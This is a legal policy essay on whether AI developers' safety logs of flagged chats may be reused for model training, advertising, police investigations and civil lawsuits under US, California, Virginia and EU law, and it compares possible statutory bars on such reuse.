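By this test, a developer would probably need consent to use flagged chats for advertising, but probably not to train a better misuse classifier. Training a general model is harder to judge. The statute lists internal research for technological development as a business purpose, which favors the developer, but people who know that a company keeps chats to catch criminals may not expect it to use those chats to develop its next product. Even a compatible use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate, so a developer that needs only a thousand flagged chats for training would struggle to justify using a million.

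The law also allows safety monitoring as a business purpose. Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, a 2023 copy of the statute, lists "security and integrity" among these purposes. This covers resisting malicious or illegal actions, helping to prosecute those responsible and protecting people's physical safety. The monitoring must still be necessary and proportionate, so safety logs are not fully exempt from the law.

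A separate exemption matters more for reuse. The statute does not restrict a business's ability to answer an official investigation or to cooperate with the police about conduct it reasonably and in good faith believes may be illegal. A developer that reports a user therefore does not have to show that the user expected the report, although the Stored Communications Act may still limit what the developer discloses.

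California restricts use in one situation. Police can order a business to keep data for 90 days while they seek a warrant or other legal order, even if the person has asked for the data to be deleted. During that time, the business may keep the data only to hand them over to the police. A rule confining safety data to safety would do the opposite, letting the company use the data and keeping them from the police. The restriction also does not apply if the business had a legal reason to refuse the deletion request, and security is one such reason, so a developer could argue that it may keep using a flagged chat.

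Virginia's exemption for security work is broader. Under *§ 59.1-582. Limitations* of the Code of Virginia, the state's privacy duties do not restrict a company's ability to detect or respond to fraud, harassment, malicious activity or any illegal activity. But a company that relies on this exemption must prove that it qualifies, and may use the data only for purposes listed in the same section, "unless otherwise allowed by this chapter".

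This comes close to limiting safety data to safety uses, but the list of permitted uses is long. It includes cooperation with the police and "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products", so a developer could still send a Virginian's flagged chat to detectives or use it to improve a model. Advertising is not on the list, but a company that had told users about it from the start might rely on another part of the law.

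### Incident reports and chatbot laws

California and New York have passed laws specifically about the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under SB 53, as passed by the California Legislature, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Such incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, or helping to make a weapon that harms more than 50 people. OpenAI's discovery of Jesse Van Rootselaar's violent messages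 would almost certainly not have qualified.

An incident report under SB 53 must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The report does not have to include anyone's chats. SB 53 sets no retention period for safety logs, but a developer that publishes a redacted safety document must keep the information it redacted for five years.

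The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law, but officials may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include users' privacy. SB 53 doesn't stop an agency that receives a report from using it in an investigation, whereas the FAA may not use pilots' reports to NASA for enforcement.

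New York's reports will contain the same four items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* puts the reporting deadline at 72 hours and says the final version dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits. Without those audits, outsiders are less likely to see how a developer handles its logs.

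Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support, give companies another reason to watch what users write. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a way of detecting suicidal thoughts and to refer users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement. From July 2027, operators in California must also report to the state each year how many referrals they made, without including personal information about users. This keeps the conversations that led to referrals out of the state's files, but SB 243 does not limit what companies do with them.

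### The European test for a new purpose

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to American developers that offer their services to people in the EU. Its purpose-limitation rule, in Article 5(1)(b), first requires developers to specify a purpose. In a 2013 joint opinion under the previous law, European regulators said that a phrase such as "IT-security purposes" would usually be too vague without more detail. A developer that tells users only that it keeps chats "for safety" may therefore have failed to specify a purpose.

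Article 6(4) sets out how to assess a new purpose:

1. The developer checks whether the person has consented to the new use, or whether an EU or national law authorises it for an important public aim such as preventing crime. If so, the developer does not need to show that the purposes are compatible.
2. Otherwise, it weighs the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards.
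3. If the purposes are incompatible, it needs consent or has to give up the new use.

Suppose the hypothetical novelist who asked about a pharmacy warehouse lives in Dublin. The developer kept the chat because a classifier flagged it as a possible theft plan. Its advertising team now wants to show the novelist ads for insomnia treatments, based on the novelist's remark that a sleeping pill isn't working.

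| Factor | The novelist's case |
|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Very weak, since selling insomnia treatments does nothing to prevent theft |
| Context | The novelist wanted help with research and expected, at most, a check for misuse |
| Nature of the data | Information about health, which has special protection |
| Consequences | Anyone who sees the screen may learn about the insomnia |
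| Safeguards | Encryption reduces the risk of a leak, but the advertisement still has to reach the same person |

Every factor counts against the advertising team. The developer would need consent, and because the data concern health, Article 9 would normally require it to be explicit. Even a first breach of the purpose-limitation rule can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

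If the developer instead wanted to use the chat to train its classifier not to mistake crime novelists for burglars, this use would probably pass, because the purposes would be closely linked, the consequences would be mild, and the developer could remove the remark about the pill. Article 5 also treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers use proper safeguards. A developer might try to describe much of its product development as research, and a regulator would have to decide how much of it qualified.

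The GDPR does not bar companies from giving safety logs to the police. Its preamble recognises that a company has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities in individual cases. Once the police have the data, a separate directive lets them use it for another criminal investigation if the law authorises this and the use is necessary and proportionate.

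The GDPR does not keep data out of private lawsuits either. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a Swedish construction company had kept an electronic register of workers for tax inspections, and its opponent in a billing dispute wanted the register as evidence of hours worked. The EU's highest court held that a judge could order the company to produce it, but had to weigh the workers' interests and consider measures such as removing names. The American judges who ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats also considered users' privacy, but a European judge must also justify using the data for a new purpose.

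### Logs and incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor how the system works. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

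An ordinary chatbot conversation usually falls outside the high-risk rules. But since 2 August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. A developer may well need its safety logs to investigate an incident, so this duty gives it a reason to keep them.

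The AI Act limits what authorities do with the information more than SB 53 does. Under Article 78, they may request only data strictly necessary to assess a risk or exercise their powers, must protect confidential information, and must delete the data when they no longer need them for the original purpose. But the article does not affect any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law, so a prosecutor may still be able to get the data. These limits apply to the authorities, not the developer, whose own copy remains subject to the GDPR.

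### Uses the law leaves open

The table applies these rules to a single flagged chat, assuming the developer has made no special promise about it and the user has not consented to the new use.

| New use | U.S. federal law | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a misuse classifier | Generally allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Training a general model | Generally allowed | Uncertain | Uncertain |
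| Personalised advertising | Allowed if not deceptive or unfair | Probably forbidden | Forbidden in a case like the novelist's |
| Reporting a suspected crime to the police | Allowed in emergencies and a few other cases | State privacy law does not prevent it | Generally allowed in individual cases |
| Evidence in an unrelated lawsuit | A judge can order it | State privacy law does not prevent it | A judge can order it after weighing privacy |

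None of these laws restricts an AI developer's safety logs to safety uses. The limits are strictest for advertising, which OpenAI has so far based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They are loosest for police and courts, where a mistake could deprive someone of their freedom. American law bans using addiction-treatment records against a patient, but it has no similar ban for AI logs. A detective who lawfully receives a chat about one crime can generally use it to investigate another.

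A rule that covered only safety logs would also miss the copy in a user's ordinary chat history. If the novelist had agreed to personalised advertising, the developer could take the remark about the sleeping pill from that history without opening the safety log.

California considered a stricter rule in AB 3119 (California Legislature, 2019), a bill from the 2019–2020 session that did not become law. It would have let businesses keep data for security or fraud prevention, but if they kept it only for those reasons, they could not have used it even for a business purpose directly related to the service. Although the bill was not written for AI, it could have stopped a developer from training a general model on a flagged chat after the user had refused training. This protection would have applied only if the developer kept the chat for security alone, so a company could have weakened it by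 giving a second reason for keeping the chat.

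## The case for and against a legal bar on other uses

Supporters of a law stricter than California's failed AB 3119 can cite ankle monitors, whose data spread from probation offices to detectives and immigration agents. The relevance of that history to AI logs depends on how similar the two kinds of data are.

### How far the comparison holds

A defendant who refuses a monitor may go to jail, but adults can avoid chatbots without that risk. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter did so daily, which means about half didn't use them. This weakens the argument that reuse is unfair because people never had a real chance to refuse. It strengthens the practical argument for a bar, because chatbot users can hold back if they distrust the system, as pilots could and people on monitors can't. The choice to avoid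 AI may shrink, as de Mello Barreto (2025) suggests in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. Once companies build AI into computers and ordinary work tools, it may become as hard to avoid as a phone.

The Fourth Amendment restricts a probation office but not a company acting on its own, and the company, unlike the office, can profit from the data by selling advertisements or training a product. Both differences strengthen the case for a statute. But de Mello Barreto points out that someone banned by one developer can move to another, so developers may need to warn each other. A bar that forbade such warnings would mostly help the people safety logs are meant to catch.

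The difference between the state and a company narrows if the government orders the company to search. Federal appeals courts have upheld the duty to report child sexual abuse material because companies remain free not to search for it. If Congress required AI developers to search their users' chats, those searches would start to resemble a probation office's, and users would have a stronger constitutional claim.

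The two databases also cover very different people. Massachusetts tracked 1,811 people on pretrial release in 2018, according to the *Brief Amicus Curiae of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in Govan's case. In that brief, the ACLU, EFF and other groups objected that searching the whole database treats everyone awaiting trial as a suspect in any new crime. The objection is stronger for AI, because a search of a chatbot's logs could cover hundreds of millions of people whom nobody has accused of anything.

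Unlike electronic monitors, which record where people were, chats record what people asked, feared or imagined. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, of whom 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than e-mail or social media posts. Nearly half had nevertheless discussed their health with ChatGPT, and more than a third their finances.

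A location record, even an imprecise one, is evidence of what someone did, while a chat may describe a thought the person never acts on. A reader can also easily mistake fiction or anger in a chat for a plan. These are good reasons to keep chats out of court. But a chat can reveal an attack before it happens, which a location record rarely does, so a bar on using chats needs an emergency exception more than a bar on using location records does.

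Agent logs record a machine's actions as well as text that people wrote. If an agent deletes a company's files by mistake, customers, investigators and auditors all have good reasons to read the list of commands it ran. The user's instructions, and any e-mails the agent opened, can be as private as a chat. A law could restrict the text that people wrote and leave the commands open to investigators. The separation wouldn't be perfect, since a command such as a web search can repeat the user's words.

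### Stored data, consent and company promises

Supporters of a bar argue that once data are stored, new users seek access to them. Florida's corrections department kept location trails to supervise offenders, and within a few years dozens of police agencies could search them. Something similar may be happening with chatbot conversations. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) reports that the government has repeatedly obtained, or tried to obtain, people's requests to chatbots for legal advice to use as evidence against them.

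A safety law can create records that people want for other purposes. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, but it has no provision that keeps users' conversations out of civil lawsuits. Daily Journal's *California's companion chatbot law may be creating discoverable records* warns that the logs could become evidence in family law cases, and proposes a limited privilege with exceptions for genuine safety disclosures. Its warning is a forecast, since the article treats the first contested request for these logs as still to come.

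An opponent of the bar could reply that some new uses are good and that judges can decide case by case which to allow. Judges can do that for evidence in a trial, but a developer doesn't need a judge's permission to train a model on flagged chats or report a user to the police.

Supporters of a bar also doubt that consent can limit reuse. The ACLU and EFF argue that a signature given to avoid jail is not consent. AI users are freer to refuse, but many don't know what they are agreeing to. In DuckDuckGo's June 2026 survey of 1,944 American adults, only 25 percent knew that law enforcement could subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo offers a private chat service, so it has an interest in such results, though it published its method.

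Users would have learned little from reading the companies' policies. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) examined 27 public documents from six American developers to learn when each might report a user to the authorities without being asked. OpenAI's safety notice limited police referrals to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but its privacy policy allowed the company to share information with governments to protect rights and property. Anthropic's documents covered serious harm to property as well as to people, and reserved "sole discretion" over reporting. None of the six companies explained whether its narrow or broad provisions took priority, or promised to tell users they had been reported.

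Consent still matters to users. Tran and colleagues gave each participant 30 invented cases in which someone shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations, with the details varied at random. People found the sharing more acceptable if they had agreed to it in advance, or if the chats were anonymous or had personal details removed. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference, nor did whether the purpose was research or advertising.

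The users didn't seem to care much about purposes, which weakens the case for confining data to one purpose. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing data regardless of who receives it. Each case also included seven details that varied, so participants may have overlooked some of them.

### Whether people hold back

Another argument for a bar is that people will avoid asking for help if others can use their words against them. The best-known evidence comes from the period after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of surveillance by the National Security Agency. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, summarises two studies. Penney found a significant fall in visits to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles, in data covering more than 81 million page views. Marthews and Tucker found a fall in Google searches for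 sensitive terms across 41 countries.

Other studies in the same review found little or no effect. Maaß and colleagues compared more than seven million comments on German Facebook pages before and after a hate-speech law took effect. They found a slight rise in the share of deleted comments but no other sign of self-censorship. Stubenvoll and Binder taught Austrian students about data collection and found no significant effect on their behaviour.

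Festic and colleagues also ran an experiment with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Every three days for six weeks, each person read a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. A random draw decided whether the notification and article mentioned online tracking. For example, one article described new American abortion bans, and the tracking version described women deleting period-tracking apps because of such bans. Participants then answered questions about how comfortable they felt engaging with the subject online.

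After the tracking versions, people's comfort with sharing an opinion was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information fell about 13 percent, and the odds that they would answer a personal question fell about 23 percent. Over the six weeks, people who happened to receive more of the tracking articles were less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal information. The effect seems real but small. The articles barely changed how watched people felt, raising the average from 3.69 to 3.77 out of five, so a more frightening event might have a larger effect.

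Chatbot users disclose a lot of personal information. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32 percent of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. One participant had talked to a chatbot at length about a father's death.

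Some users worry about the authorities. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), an interview study about reproductive health, some women feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion. A participant in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) feared that someone would report them for expressing political dissatisfaction. These interviews show that the fears exist, but not how common they are.

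People may confide in chatbots partly because they don't know who can read the conversations. If so, each publicised arrest could make them more careful. In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. According to Cheon and colleagues, Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and police arrested her for making a written threat.

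The closest evidence about people in crisis comes from outside AI. Cheon and colleagues cite research finding that fear of forced intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. The Transformer opinion article *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that the same fear keeps some people from calling the 988 crisis line, although the service involves the police only as a last resort.

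None of these studies tested whether a legal bar would make people more open. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) came closest in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*. They asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to do so. Participants said that being able to delete conversations or a whole account would increase their willingness most, more than a training opt-out or processing on their own device. But they often doubted that the controls would work as promised, and they might doubt a legal bar too.

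Fear of reuse might also push people toward systems that nobody monitors, such as a model they download and run on their own computer. A bar could keep cautious but harmless users on monitored services. It would do less to keep attackers there, since they already have reason to leave to avoid being caught by the developer. People on ankle monitors can escape tracking only by removing the device or letting its battery run out, and they risk jail if they do. The Florida and San Francisco studies did not measure whether police access to the data led more people to do so.

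### Threats, trials and audits

A bar would be hard to defend if it stopped a developer from warning the police about a planned massacre, as many Canadians wished OpenAI had done before Tumbler Ridge. Lior, whose proposal Cheon and colleagues summarise, thinks AI companies could owe a narrow duty to protect or warn. The duty would be modelled on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case that requires therapists to use reasonable care to protect a dangerous patient's intended victim. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, understood the wish to hold someone accountable for Tumbler Ridge but argued that making companies legally responsible for reporting private chats would undermine privacy.

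Cheon and colleagues take a position between these two. They would allow a police referral only after a person has judged, from facts in the conversation, that there is a serious risk to life or physical safety. The danger should normally be imminent and the target identifiable. They make an exception for concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon or scouting a location, when the user has not mentioned a date or a victim. A law could permit referrals on these terms and still restrict how prosecutors use the chat later.

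Keeping chats out of court also has drawbacks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege" because people confide in chatbots much as they do in doctors and lawyers. *AI Privilege*, a briefing from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, sets out Ira Robbins's objections. He argues that existing privileges typically protect relationships in which a professional has duties to the client. AI companies have no comparable duties. The briefing adds that it is hard to justify hiding chats from judges while the company reads them for training or advertising, and that people might put damaging material through a chatbot just to conceal it. Companies' own use of chats is a reason to restrict developers as well as courts, rather than to reject a bar.

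A strict bar could also deprive an innocent defendant of evidence. A chat may show that someone was at home when a crime happened, much as Schwitzgebel thought location records might clear a wrongly accused parolee. If the protection belongs to the user, the user can waive it, but that doesn't help a defendant whose best evidence is another person's confession to a chatbot. For such cases, a legislature could copy the exception for criminal trials in the law on hospital error reports.

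Victims may sue the developer itself. Kwesi and colleagues note that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, settled a first wave of lawsuits in January 2026 over claims that such chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. Parents who sue need their child's conversations, and a total bar would let the company withhold the best evidence of what its product had written. A law that forbade only the use of chats against the user would avoid this problem. The parents could still face questions about their own chats. Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations With AI Become Evidence* reports legal scholars' warnings that personal injury cases could draw on chat histories.

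Outside auditors need some access too. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) complains that the criteria, numbers and error rates of police referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public. To find out how often a developer reports harmless people, someone has to read at least some of the chats behind the reports. A bar that kept auditors out would hide the developer's mistakes as well as the users' secrets.

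Safety research depends on reusing logs, for example to train classifiers on flagged chats or to search old chats for a newly discovered jailbreak. Researchers can often work from summaries or from text without personal details, as Anthropic did with Clio. But a legal bar would still need an exception for this research, and a developer could then describe other work as safety research.

### What counts as safety

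Developers already use the word "safety" broadly. Cheon and colleagues found that most of the six companies' policies grouped safety with rights or property. Microsoft, for example, reserved the right to tell the police about crimes against itself, its employees or its customers. Developers could comply in name only with a law that allowed any "safety" use. Anthropic could search its logs for rivals copying Claude, and any developer could train its next product on flagged chats by arguing that the new model would refuse more dangerous requests.

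Even careful readers disagree about such wording. Three researchers on Cheon's team separately judged whether each of the six companies limited police referrals to risks to life or physical safety. Although they worked from written guidelines and the full documents, all three agreed on only four of the companies.

A legislature could define safety by listing the harms it covers. De Mello Barreto suggests that automated systems might look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. A developer would find it hard to justify using logs for advertising or competition under that list, but the list would also exclude attacks by lone gunmen.

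Alternatively, lawmakers could list the forbidden uses, so that nobody has to decide whether a divorce case or an advertisement concerns safety. A statute that barred monitoring data from trials for new crimes would have left the appeals courts in Lambus and Jackson much less room to treat police work as part of supervision. But lawmakers can't list uses that nobody has thought of yet. Requiring developers to announce any new use before starting it would partly solve this, and would at least allow the public debate that Koops considers missing from function creep.

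### Five designs and one conversation

The invented novelist's chat about a pharmacy warehouse shows how different laws would work in practice. A classifier flagged the chat on 3 March 2026, and a reviewer decided that it was probably research. Suppose that five issues then arise:

- The developer wants to train its next general model on the chat.
- Its advertising team wants to use the remark about a sleeping pill to sell insomnia treatments.
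- On 24 March somebody burgles the warehouse, and a week later a detective asks the developer who had enquired about the guards.
- In June the novelist's spouse subpoenas the chat in a custody dispute, looking for evidence of drug use.
- In another version of events, the novelist's next message on 3 March states that the writer is outside the warehouse with a gun and will shoot a guard when the shift changes. It may be dialogue for chapter 9.

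Each rule in the table is assumed to cover every copy the developer holds, including the ordinary chat history. Otherwise the detective and the spouse could ask for the chat history instead. Like the addiction-treatment law, the bar on named uses requires a court order and a very serious crime before investigators can use a record against someone.

| Design | Training | Advertising | Police request | Civil subpoena | Gun message |
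|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total bar | Misuse classifier only | Forbidden | Refused, even with a warrant | Refused | Developer may block the account but not call the police |
| Bar on named uses | Misuse classifier only | Forbidden | Refused, because a burglary is not serious enough | Refused unless the novelist agrees | Police may act to stop a shooting, but need a judge's approval to prosecute over the chat |
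| Warrant rule | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if a judge approves the search | Allowed | Developer may call the police |
| Deletion after 14 days | Allowed until deletion | Allowed until deletion | Nothing left, unless someone had it preserved | Nothing left, unless someone had it preserved | Developer may call the police |
| Storage the developer cannot read | Developer cannot use the text | Possible only if software in the system picks the advertisement | Police must get the chat from the novelist | Spouse must get the chat from the novelist | Software can respond, but no employee can read the message |

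A total bar is the simplest to explain. Australia's COVIDSafe law came close to one, but it protected records of which phones had been near each other, and those were unlikely to reveal a planned shooting. A chat with an AI might, so a legislature would almost certainly add an exception for emergencies. It would then have to decide what the police could do with the chat afterwards.

Two published proposals to limit specific uses of monitoring data disagree on whether it could be used as evidence of other crimes. Cheon and colleagues would require separate approval from a judge before the state punished a user for the conversation itself, but prosecutors could still use the chat as evidence of other crimes in the ordinary way. De Mello Barreto, writing about a possible system of compulsory monitoring, suggests that a statute could forbid the police to use the data for anything except preventing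 catastrophic harm, even if they found evidence of something else.

Suppose the police read the novelist's whole conversation after the gun message and learn that the sleeping pills came from an illegal seller. Under the proposal by Cheon and colleagues, prosecutors could use the remark about the pills without restriction but would need a judge's approval to charge the novelist over the threat. Under de Mello Barreto's, they couldn't use the remark at all. De Mello Barreto's rule gives people more reason to speak freely, while requiring a judge's approval protects them when the case against them consists only of words. Cheon and colleagues add that some threat laws apply only if the threat reaches another person, so it is unclear whether a message to a chatbot qualifies.

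Civil-liberties groups have mostly asked for a rule requiring police to get a warrant. EFF, the ACLU and the libertarian Cato Institute oppose warrantless police access to the location data of people awaiting trial. An emergency exception could address the San Francisco sheriff's concern about fast-moving events. For AI chats, Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that speakers at a 2026 privacy conference thought police must generally get a warrant, although the law firm calls the question open.

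Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read *Chatrie* as protecting sensitive data that a person shares in order to use a service, rather than data the person wants the company itself to see or use. Under this test, the novelist's chat would probably be protected. But the detective is looking for everyone who asked about the guards, and the Supreme Court did not settle the rules for such reverse searches.

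A strict judge might require probable cause that everyone on the resulting list committed the crime, and would refuse the detective a warrant. During oral argument, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested a looser standard, under which everyone on the list must be likely to provide evidence, as a suspect or a witness. A judge might grant the warrant under that standard if very few people had asked about the guards. In Govan's case, the ACLU asked for extra protection for uninvolved people whose names turn up in a search. The novelist would need that protection here. A warrant rule also wouldn't restrict the advertisement, the training or the spouse's subpoena.

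Deletion protects the novelist from the detective and the spouse without anyone having to interpret a statute. It also matches what the users in Kwesi's study wanted. But a preservation request can prevent deletion, as Christakis observes. Deletion also doesn't undo earlier training or help a developer catch an attacker who works slowly.

A government might require developers to keep records for longer. De Mello Barreto compares this option with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks record certain transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. De Mello Barreto thinks intimate conversations may deserve stronger protection than bank records.

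Storing data in a form the developer can't read protects it from nearly everyone. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that a company generally can't hand over what it can't access, and Google's change to its location service has already had this effect on geofence warrants. But copies may remain on the user's phone, text that leaves the protected system for human safety review becomes readable again, and the company could later weaken the system.

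The main drawback is that nobody at the developer can judge whether the gun message is dialogue from a novel. A bank that holds its own monitoring data can ask its staff to read an alert, but a person using a chatbot at home has no staff to ask. The software could send the developer only a warning category, and the developer would then have to either ignore the alert or report the user, who may be a novelist, without having read the message.

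A legislature could combine some of these designs. A bar on named uses would cover training and advertising, which a warrant rule does not, and early deletion would limit the damage if someone violated the bar.

### Penalties, audits and who could sue

The spouse's lawyer has to ask a court for the chat, so a judge could enforce the bar by refusing, as judges do with road-hazard surveys. Training happens inside the company, where no judge would see it. A law banning training on the logs would need a reliable record of who opened the data and why, an outside auditor who could compare that record with the models' training data, and fines that outweigh the benefit of breaking the ban.

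Police could also use a restricted chat to find other evidence. A court could exclude that evidence as well, much as the FAA's rule covers information derived from a pilot's report. But the defence would first have to learn that the chat led police to the evidence, so police would need to record every chat they received and disclose it to the defendant.

De Mello Barreto suggests creating independent boards to review how monitoring changes over time, and letting users sue if someone improperly accesses or shares their data. But users can't sue over a disclosure they never learn about. Cheon and colleagues want companies to tell users about a police referral once the danger has passed, or to record the reason if telling them would obstruct an investigation. Similarly, American health privacy law already lets patients ask for a list of certain disclosures, including those made to prevent a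 serious threat.

Even a user who knows about a breach may struggle to prove a loss. If a developer trained a model on the novelist's chats, the novelist would not lose any money. A law could let users recover a fixed sum for each violation without proving a loss, or let a state attorney general sue on behalf of everyone affected. Legislators would also have to decide whether only account holders could sue. The novelist's spouse and children may appear in the chats, and they never agreed to the developer's terms.
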